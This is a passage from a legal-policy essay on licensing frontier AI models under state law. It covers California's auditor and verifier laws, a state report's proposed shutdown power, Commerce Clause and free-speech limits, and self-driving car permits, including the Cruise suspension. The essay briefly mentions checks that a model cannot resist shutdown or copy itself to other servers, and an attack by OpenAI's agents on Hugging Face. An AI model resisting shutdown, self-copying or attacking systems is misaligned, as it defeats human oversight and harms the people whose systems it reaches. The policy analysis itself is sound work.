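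The hypothetical developer that trains in one state and sells in all fifty could comply with all three laws without asking for permission. It would publish its framework for California, file and pay in New York, and give auditors access for Illinois. Even if all three states objected to its newest model, none could use these provisions to keep it off the market.

### Approval for auditors, but not for developers

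Audits are useful only if the auditors are competent and willing to displease their clients. California passed two laws in September 2026 to address this: SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

A much bolder early version of SB 813, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models as safe. Each designation would have lasted three years, and the organizations could have withdrawn a certificate from a model that no longer met their requirements. Certification would have been optional, but if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

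That presumption was a clever incentive, but it would also have given developers good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and a lenient certificate would have put the people their models hurt at a disadvantage. Lawmakers later dropped the presumption. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write standards for auditors. Lawmakers also dropped this commission, which would have had seats for AI businesses, an academic, workers and the president of the state accountancy board, among others.

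The final law requires the Government Operations Agency to take steps by January 1, 2028 to select and regulate independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a separate state registry for AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the July version, called the verification organizations "effectively super-auditors" because they would judge whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum.

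Newsom ordered the agency to speed up. It must publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. That would be just in time for the audits in Illinois. Since the two states regulate mostly the same developers, auditors who qualify in California may well do much of the Illinois work.

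Neither California law licenses developers. An organization needs the state's designation to call itself an independent verification organization, but a developer that never hires one can still train and sell models. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, published by McNerney's office when the two linked their bills, described the planned standards as voluntary. The July version also provided that ignoring a standard would not by itself make a developer liable.

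Some developers already give outside evaluators access to their models. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, promising them deep access to its models and internal systems. METR's assessments will cover OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The agreements offer more access than any of the three states' laws clearly guarantees. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and could choose different ones next time. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

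### What California's report recommends

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes making outside checks compulsory. The agency wrote it with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI regulation. The proposal has no legal force until the legislature acts on it.

The report starts with binding standards. Under SB 53 each developer writes its own safety framework, but the agency wants the state to set a baseline for safety, security and transparency that developers would have to meet. The intended scope is not entirely clear. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the press release that accompanied the report, refers to "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency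 shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The narrower reading makes more sense because the report is about catastrophic risk, and a small company with a credit-scoring program is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Independent verification organizations would then turn the standards into tests. They would assess models continually, from training through deployment, and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The agency recommends that the state license these organizations and revoke the licenses of any that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that officials consider assigning verifiers to developers, so that a company could no longer pick its own. Assigning verifiers is probably the best answer to the problem Saurous described, though a verifier might still hope to work for the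 company later.

Developers would pay the verifiers, plus a surcharge to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection, CalMatters reports.

The shutdown power, or "kill switch", has attracted more attention than any other part of the report. The developer would be responsible for containing its own model and need a tested plan to do it. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes plans that cover stopping training, disabling AI agents and restricting access to the system, in coordination with the cloud companies that run the hardware. Independent experts would periodically check that a model could not resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers.

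The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people were losing control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it, but would have to obey in the meantime.

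American law has long allowed the government to act in an emergency before a judge has heard the case. In 1906 Chicago health inspectors ordered a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The company said it was entitled to a hearing first. In North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the food could poison people while the parties argued, and the owner could sue for damages later if the inspectors were wrong.

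The precedent helps California, but inspectors can look at a chicken and be fairly sure it is rotten, whereas experts may disagree about whether a frontier model is out of control. A mistaken shutdown could also cut off millions of customers and cost the developer far more than the state would ever pay in damages. Quick access to a judge is therefore more important for AI than it was for poultry. Anthropic seems to want judges involved from the start. In October 2026 it wrote to Newsom that courts should have the authority to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

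A shutdown power is similar to the power to suspend a license, but it is weaker. An agency can refuse a license when the evidence about an applicant is unclear, but to order a shutdown the state needs strong evidence that a particular model is about to do something terrible. A shutdown order may also come too late. The report concedes that a model already running on outside servers is hard to disable, so the state could do little about one whose weights had been stolen or published.

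On the other hand, the state would not have to judge every new model. It could concentrate on the few that worried the verifiers, which is a big advantage for an agency with a small staff.

The last major recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap the practice if it threatened to cause a catastrophe.

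This is the closest the report comes to a development license. A uniform cap would work like a speed limit, restricting developers without requiring them to ask permission. If officials could let particular companies exceed it, those companies would need a license for that kind of research. Either version would be hard to enforce. Computing power is easy enough to measure, but engineers at AI companies use AI for much of their ordinary work, and it isn't obvious when a model that writes code for the next model has started to design it.

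### What lawmakers have drafted so far

As of December 1, 2026, lawmakers had not formally introduced a bill based on the report because they could not introduce new bills until the legislature returned on December 7. Newsom, who leaves office in January, said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

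On December 1 he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing to implement them. He did not name the lawmakers, but Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, mentions two likely candidates: McNerney, who has proposed state safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and State Senator Josh Becker, who has proposed a bill to pace AI development.

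Becker's bill, the Frontier AI Safety Act, would make major developers devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish what they spend and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. This could slow a company down by diverting researchers from other work, but the company would not have to wait for anyone's approval.

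The next governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably have more influence over the result than Newsom. Becerra has called the report a starting point and promised to work with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He did not mention approval before release. Newsom has also urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, focuses on transparency instead.

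### Whether a verifier's approval is a license

The November report would have verifiers test models and report to the state. Suppose the legislature went further and barred developers from releasing a frontier model until a verifier had approved it.

Some in the industry already support a similar approach. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes. He argued that a qualified third party should test them and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they are not safe enough. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a private standards body to test models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modeling one on the Financial Industry Regulatory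 Authority, a private organization that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision.

Such a rule would work like a license, although supporters could say it isn't one because a private engineer, rather than an official, would approve a model's release. State law would make release without that approval illegal, and the state would choose who could give it. A developer whose verifier said no would be in the same position as one whose application an agency had refused.

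California's smog checks work similarly. Private garages perform the emissions test, but it is still mandatory because the state will not renew the registration of many older cars until they pass. The state also licenses the garages, specifies the test and provides a referee for drivers who dispute the result.

A better objection is that a developer refused by one verifier could go to another. This would weaken the license, and perhaps make it useless if one verifier were known to approve everything, but the developer would still need some verifier's approval. If the state assigned verifiers, as the report suggests it might, the developer could not choose its own.

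So a mandatory approval is a license in substance. It would be a deployment license if it applied to models offered to Californians, and also a development license if a verifier had to approve each stage of training. A legislature would not avoid the legal risks of licensing by having a private body grant the approval instead of a public one.

### Whether a state may leave the decision to a private body

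States rely on private organizations for some important decisions. In most states, for example, aspiring lawyers have generally needed a degree from a law school accredited by the private American Bar Association. There is no general rule that only officials may judge whether someone meets a public standard.

But the Constitution sets limits. A Seattle ordinance allowed a home for the elderly poor in a residential district only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property agreed. In Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that requirement because the neighbors could refuse out of selfishness or whim and nobody could review their decision.

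A state that gave AI verifiers the final say, with no standards and no appeal, would risk the same result. California's plan would avoid most of this problem, since the state would write the standards and could revoke a verifier's license. The legislature would still have to add a way for developers to challenge a refusal. Judging by its published summaries, the report doesn't provide one, presumably because its verifiers would have no power to refuse.

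Who controls the private body also matters. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, told non-dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. The U.S. Supreme Court held in North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015) that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is not immune from federal antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

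Verifiers that do not build frontier models should be at less risk under this rule than the dentists were. A standards body run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would be at much greater risk, because it could keep a smaller rival's model off the market. A state could probably use such a body only if officials reviewed its decisions and could overturn them.

The safest arrangement legally is for the verifier to test the model and recommend a decision, and for a state agency to make the decision. But the agency would then need people who understood frontier models well enough to disagree with the verifier, and private verification is attractive partly because the state doesn't have to find and pay many such people. If the agency hires too few, it will tend to approve whatever the verifier recommends, and a developer that gets an unfavorable decision could argue that the state doesn't really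 supervise the verifier.

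## Interstate commerce and free speech as limits on a state license

The Commerce Clause and the First Amendment limit what a state may do even if Congress never passes an AI law, whether an official or a private verifier makes the licensing decision. The Commerce Clause protects trade between the states. The First Amendment is relevant because developers write code and their models produce words. A developer that challenged a state license today would probably rely on both, since it has no federal AI statute to cite.

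### A ban on pork from confined pigs

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this a limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Even when Congress has not acted, a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. Chief Justice Marshall found the idea attractive in Gibbons v. Ogden, the 1824 steamboat case, but only later justices made it a rule.

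The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs that lack the room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from the offspring of such pigs. The ban applies wherever the pigs live, and because California imports almost all its pork, most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere. Two farming groups sued, estimating that compliance would raise farms' production costs by 9.2 percent, and lost by five votes to four.

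The core of the doctrine is a rule against protectionism, which bars a state from using its laws to favor its own businesses over competitors from other states. In 1935, for example, the Court refused to enforce New York laws that kept out cheap milk from Vermont. The pork producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian farmers no better than anyone else, so they needed another argument.

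An AI license could easily pass this test, because a legislature has no need to treat out-of-state developers worse. A legislature might still be tempted to favor local companies, for example by deciding applications faster for those that build data centers in the state, or by allowing only residents to hold a license, as some states have tried for cannabis. Either rule would probably be discriminatory. Oldham's California measure instead burdened companies with researchers in California and spared their rivals in Texas, and the doctrine does not stop a state from treating its own businesses worse.

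The producers argued instead that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. They relied on three older cases about the prices of milk, liquor and beer. All nine justices rejected the argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, said that the laws in those cases were invalid because they deliberately deprived out-of-state sellers of a price advantage. He added that a general rule against effects in other states would threaten many ordinary laws, including income taxes and environmental rules.

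Gorsuch did keep part of the old rule. In a footnote he distinguished Edgar v. MITE Corp. (1982), which concerned an Illinois law requiring anyone bidding to take over certain companies to register the bid with a state official, who could block it. The law applied even to share sales that took place entirely outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state, and the pork decision does not protect a law like that.

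### How the justices divided on weighing costs and benefits

The producers also relied on Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc. (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona, which would have required the grower to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. The Court struck down the order. It said a law that treats everyone evenly and serves a legitimate local interest is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

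Most of the justices in the pork case saw Pike mainly as a way to detect hidden protectionism, though they did not rule out other uses. The justices disagreed on whether judges could weigh a moral objection to cruelty against farmers' costs, and on whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden.

| Justices | Could judges weigh the costs and benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Result they favored |
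|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the suit |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let a lower court reconsider |

Six justices thought judges could do the weighing, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden, but only four thought both, one short of the majority the producers needed.

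Justice Amy Coney Barrett might vote differently in a case about AI. She thought that judges could not compare a moral interest with economic costs. Economists routinely put a price on preventing deaths and cyberattacks, so she might be willing to weigh the benefits of a license meant to prevent them against its costs. If she did, and the other justices kept to their positions, a developer that showed a substantial burden could get its case heard.

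The state could still win that case, because preventing a catastrophe is a large benefit. But it would have to show that its license made a catastrophe less likely, which is difficult if a developer can train the same model in a neighboring state. Arizona's packing order also suggests that a state should avoid requiring developers to use in-state testing laboratories when equally good ones exist elsewhere, because that would look a lot like requiring an unnecessary packing plant.

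### A deployment license that changes a model for everyone

Critics of state AI laws often complain that one state ends up governing the whole country. A frontier model is so expensive to train that a developer is unlikely to train a second one for a single state. If New York licensed only models trained with certain safeguards, people in Ohio would probably get the same model, along with any loss of usefulness, although nobody in Ohio had voted for the rule. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made a similar point about pork, arguing that California's market is so lucrative that its rules affect how companies operate almost everywhere.

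The reply is that a state's law binds only companies that choose to sell there. The U.S. Supreme Court held that companies that sell in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States". Pork producers could give all their pigs more room, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. Justice Gorsuch also pointed out that if courts treated a law as more burdensome because the state's market is large, voters in small states would have more power to regulate than voters in large ones.

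I find the reply more convincing for some license conditions than for others.

A developer can adjust filters and refusals for customers in one state, much as companies already withhold some features from particular countries. It cannot easily change how it trained the model, so if a license condition covers training, the developer must either comply everywhere or leave the state.

Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented in part, cared most about farmers who did not want to sell in California but alleged that they would have to comply anyway, because packing companies mix meat from many farms and sell the cuts nationwide. A developer that sells directly to the public can turn away customers in one state, but a Texas company might build the developer's model into accounting software and sell it in New York. If New York's license made the developer answerable for that sale, the developer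 would be in a similar position to the farmers. A state could avoid the problem by requiring licenses only from companies that offer a model there themselves.

Developers might do better to compare their services to trucks, because courts have been stricter with state laws that interfere with interstate transportation. In Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so drivers crossing between the two states had to stop and change them. The Court struck down the Illinois law. Gorsuch wrote that "Pigs are not trucks or trains," and most license conditions do not create this kind of conflict either. But the comparison would hold if one state made a developer keep records of conversations that another made it delete. The dormant Commerce Clause might then resolve the conflict between the two state laws, which the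 Supremacy Clause cannot do.

### A development license that reaches other states

A development license is easiest to defend legally when it covers only training inside the state, because the data center and its operators are there and a state has always had power over people and property within its borders.

Suppose instead that California required a license for every frontier training run by a company that does business in California, including runs in Texas. This would resemble the Illinois takeover law, which let a state official stop a nationwide transaction. A majority of the Court in Edgar found that the law's nationwide reach obviously burdened interstate commerce. Other parts of the Constitution, including the Due Process Clause, also limit a state's power over what people do elsewhere. California would have a somewhat stronger case if engineers in San Francisco directed the Texas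 run, because the state would then be regulating work done partly in California.

The state could get much of what it wanted by banning the sale in California of models that developers had trained without its approval. Proposition 12 works this way. It kept Iowa farmers' pork out of California shops if they didn't rebuild their barns, but it did not order them to rebuild. A sales ban is legally very different from a direct order to out-of-state producers, though the practical difference may be small.

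A sales ban has one big gap, however. It cannot reach a model that a developer uses only inside the company.

Congress could remove these doubts by authorizing states to regulate in ways that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, as it did for insurance in 1945.

### Encryption code and prior restraint

A state license would also face First Amendment scrutiny if a court decided that it restricted speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech until the government approves it, because they let an official suppress an idea before the public hears it.

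In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other researchers. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to export it. The Commerce Department later took over the rules, which treated posting encryption code online as an export because foreigners could download it. The same code in a printed book generally needed no license.

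Two of the three judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code also makes a computer do something, but Fletcher replied that speech keeps its protection even when it also has a function.

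She distinguished the license from a building permit. A city could use building permits to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but it would rarely get the chance, and such permits apply to everyone. Under the encryption rules, officials regularly reviewed scientists' writing.

Fletcher then applied the safeguards from Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the censors could hold up a film for too long with too little supervision. A licensing scheme for speech has to meet three requirements:

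- The official can delay the speech only for a short, fixed period.
- A court can review the decision quickly.
- The official has to go to court to stop the speech, and has to prove that it is unprotected.

The encryption rules met none of these requirements. The department had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not challenge the decision in court.

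Bernstein left open whether code is speech, though people sometimes cite it as having settled the question. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's brief order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* withdrew the court's earlier opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules a few months later, and the larger panel never ruled. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls a 1997 district court ruling in Bernstein's favor the leading case on encryption and free speech, but that ruling does not bind other courts.

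The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a safer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The court agreed with Fletcher that the First Amendment protects source code, but it gave more weight to what the code could do. It said courts should consider a program's function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech. The government must still show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the license requirement was valid, because the rules had changed.

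Junger's case is better for a state than Bernstein's because it lets courts consider evidence of danger. California could now offer such evidence, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but it would be harder for the state to prove that a license would have prevented the attack.

### Whether developers are speaking

Three more recent Supreme Court cases bear on how far the First Amendment protects developers. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that required licensed pregnancy centers to post a notice about state-funded abortions. It rejected the theory that people have less freedom of speech because they work in a licensed profession.

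In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a Colorado law that forbade licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, had challenged it. The Court held, eight to one, that the law discriminated against her point of view. It said Colorado could not turn her speech into conduct by calling it treatment, or defend the ban as ordinary licensing, because licensing laws have traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications rather than their opinions.

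In *SCOTUS to Colorado*, the technology trade group NetChoice argues that the decision will also protect expression online. That is plausible, but Chiles only talked. AI developers also run data centers, guard model weights and release agents that can use other people's computers, and an agent that breaks into a server isn't expressing anyone's opinion.

The third case, Moody v. NetChoice (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a company expresses itself when it selects posts for a feed under its own content rules. Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if the company left the choices to an AI.

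How these cases apply depends on what the developer is doing. Training a model looks mostly like conduct. The developer runs calculations on thousands of chips, and a license required above 10^26 operations applies regardless of what the model will say. The developer could reply that a state can restrict speech by restricting what speakers need to produce it. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. A license required of only a few companies whose products generate text resembles that tax. But a state can point to dangers specific to frontier models, while Minnesota had no good reason to single out newspapers.

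Publishing weights is closer to speech, since a licensing law would forbid publishing them without a license. However, the judges who protected source code did so largely because people can read it, and nobody can read billions of numbers and understand what they mean. On the other hand, researchers publish weights to share their work, and the Sixth Circuit compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. A court might well treat the publication as protected speech but still take the danger very seriously, particularly because a developer cannot take weights back once others have copied them.

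The most difficult case is a paid service that answers customers' questions. The answers are in words, and a developer that trains its model to follow written principles could claim to be doing what the social media companies did in Moody. Courts have not settled whether the answers are the developer's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Customers may also have a right to receive the answers, even if no human wrote them.

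### What a license would need in order to survive

A deployment license would be much easier to defend if its conditions dealt with testing, security and incident response, which resemble a professional's qualifications. A condition about what a model may say would probably have to survive strict scrutiny, so the state would have to prove the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A ban on politically biased answers would almost certainly fail that test, but a ban on instructions for making nerve agents would have a reasonable chance of passing. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even though the ban restricted what people could say.

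The licensing standard also has to limit the official's discretion. An official could use the character and fitness test in Vanel's New York bill to punish a developer for its chatbot's politics. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded records from several AI companies because some of their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A licensing official could also threaten to revoke a company's license, a power the attorney general did not have.

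How fast the state must decide on an application depends on how a court classifies the license. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Court held that Freedman's full safeguards do not apply to a permit scheme that does not depend on the content of speech. Chicago needed only clear standards and effective judicial review. A license based on computing power and security tests might qualify for the same treatment.

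If Freedman applied, Vanel's bill would be in serious trouble because the secretary might take more than a year to review a rewritten system. Oldham's short emergency orders would come closer to satisfying Freedman, but the developer would still have to go to court to challenge one. The shutdown power in California's November report has the same weakness. A cautious legislature would require the agency to ask a judge within days to extend any order, which is roughly what Anthropic proposed to Newsom.

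Testing a frontier model properly can take weeks, so a deadline might force the agency to decide before its evaluators had finished. The agency could start the deadline period only once the developer had handed over the model and complete test results, though a court would want to be sure that the agency wasn't using requests for more information to delay a decision indefinitely.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

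Courts may soon say more about these questions in a dispute over AB 2013, a California law that Elon Musk's company xAI wants to block. xAI has also sued Colorado over its AI Act. Since January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. Developers do not have to reveal their weights or complete datasets. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries.

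xAI argues that the law compels it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It was able to sue before anyone had enforced the law against it because California would not rule out doing so, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A developer could probably challenge a license equally early.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help consumers choose between models. States have more freedom to regulate commercial speech. xAI claimed that California was indirectly trying to influence its models' views, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails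 to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he thought the company had relied too much on "generalizations and hypotheticals". He nevertheless saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, sided with California on the speech claim. In its brief, which Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* summarizes, it argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit heard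 the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

A victory for California would help a licensing state only a little, because AB 2013, unlike a license, does not require an official to approve anything before a developer releases a model. A victory for xAI could do more damage, since every license application involves compulsory disclosure. The state could protect trade secrets by keeping applications confidential, but that would not help if the court held that California may not compel developers to describe their training data at all. Bernal's reasoning offers limited support for a deployment license with conditions on outputs, since he upheld AB 2013 for now partly because it does not try to influence outputs.

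## Self-driving cars and virtual currency, licensed by states before Congress acted

States licensed two new technologies before Congress had passed a law on either. California's permit rules for testing self-driving cars took effect in 2014, and New York began licensing virtual currency firms in 2015. Both schemes are still in force. Congress has since legislated on one kind of virtual currency but not on self-driving cars.

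### Who approves the car and who lets it drive

The federal and state governments share responsibility for regulating ordinary cars. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for how vehicles perform, such as how quickly they must stop. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and the agency does not approve models before they go on sale. The states register cars, license drivers and write traffic laws.

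This division assumes that the car and the driver are separate. In a self-driving car, the driver is a piece of equipment, so both governments have a claim to regulate it.

Under 49 U.S.C. 30103, as published by govinfo, when a federal standard is in effect, a state standard covering "the same aspect of performance" must be identical to it. NHTSA has no standard for how well software must drive, so a state that writes one has no federal standard to match.

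The U.S. Supreme Court read this clause literally in Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick (1995). Two trucks without antilock brakes had jackknifed in Georgia, killing one person and badly injuring another. The manufacturers argued that federal law barred the resulting lawsuits. NHTSA had written a standard for truck brakes, but a court had suspended the relevant part in 1978, and nothing had replaced it when the trucks crashed. The justices unanimously allowed the suits to proceed. Like Sprietsma, the boat propeller case, Myrick concerned damages and not a license. It is more useful than Sprietsma to a licensing state because the car statute, unlike the boating statute, cannot displace state rules where no federal rule exists.

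States have less room to regulate each time NHTSA writes a new standard. California now requires some self-driving cars to have a two-way voice link for emergency workers and an indicator showing that the software is in control. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that federal law may preempt such design requirements. If it did, California would lose those requirements but might keep its permit system.

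### What California's permits require

In 2012, California's legislature told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for self-driving cars. The first rules, for testing with a driver behind the wheel, took effect in September 2014. According to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 50 manufacturers held testing permits by the time the DMV finished its rules for driverless cars in 2018. The DMV proposed a major revision in April 2025 and adopted it on April 28, 2026, allowing driverless heavy trucks in the state.

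California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* forbids anyone to operate a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road except as the regulations permit. A company that wants to run driverless cars first tests them with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for a deployment permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 miles at each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Truck companies may do most of those miles in other states, but they need at least 200,000 in California.

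The most important part of the application is a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. It has to cover the software, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations, among other things, and the department may ask outside experts to review it. NHTSA has invited companies to submit voluntary safety assessments for nearly a decade, but it does not approve or comment on them, and Covington notes that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions. California can insist on more because a company that submits a vague description may not get its permit.

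Applicants must also show that they can pay damages, and certify that their vehicles meet federal standards or have a federal exemption. The cars must carry a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The application fee is $3,275, a tiny fraction of the cost of a million test miles.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* requires the department to approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the vehicles do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules do not define the phrase, so officials have a lot of discretion. A company needs fresh approval, and usually more test miles, before it moves into a new area, uses a new type of road, raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour or makes any of four other changes. It does not need fresh approval for a new version of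 the driving software, and it must promise to keep updating that software. Vanel's AI bill in New York would have had an official review new versions of the code, which is much harder to do well.

Companies with permits have to report collisions, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send a notice to its manufacturer, which must answer within 72 hours. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

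A deployment permit has no expiry date, but the department can restrict it by making the company run fewer cars, keep them out of bad weather or put a human back in the vehicle. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, normally on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it finds an imminent hazard or learns that the company misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. A company that loses its permit without that notice can get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the hearing officer works for the department.

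### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission to run 300 driverless cars in San Francisco. In August 2023 the department halved that number after one of them collided with a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

On October 2 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian on Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

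The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise insisted it had shown officials the whole video. A law firm it hired later found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

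The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could not get its permits back until it satisfied the department. Two days after the suspension, the company also stopped its driverless cars in every other state, which California had no power to order. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in San Francisco. The suspension therefore had much the same result as revoking the permits, which the department never formally did.

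The case shows how quickly a licensing agency can act. The department took the cars off the road in 22 days without first having to prove anything to a judge. It could also respond in proportion, letting Cruise continue testing with safety drivers. But the permits did not prevent the injury, and neither did halving the fleet after the department noticed a problem in August.

### The federal bills on self-driving vehicles

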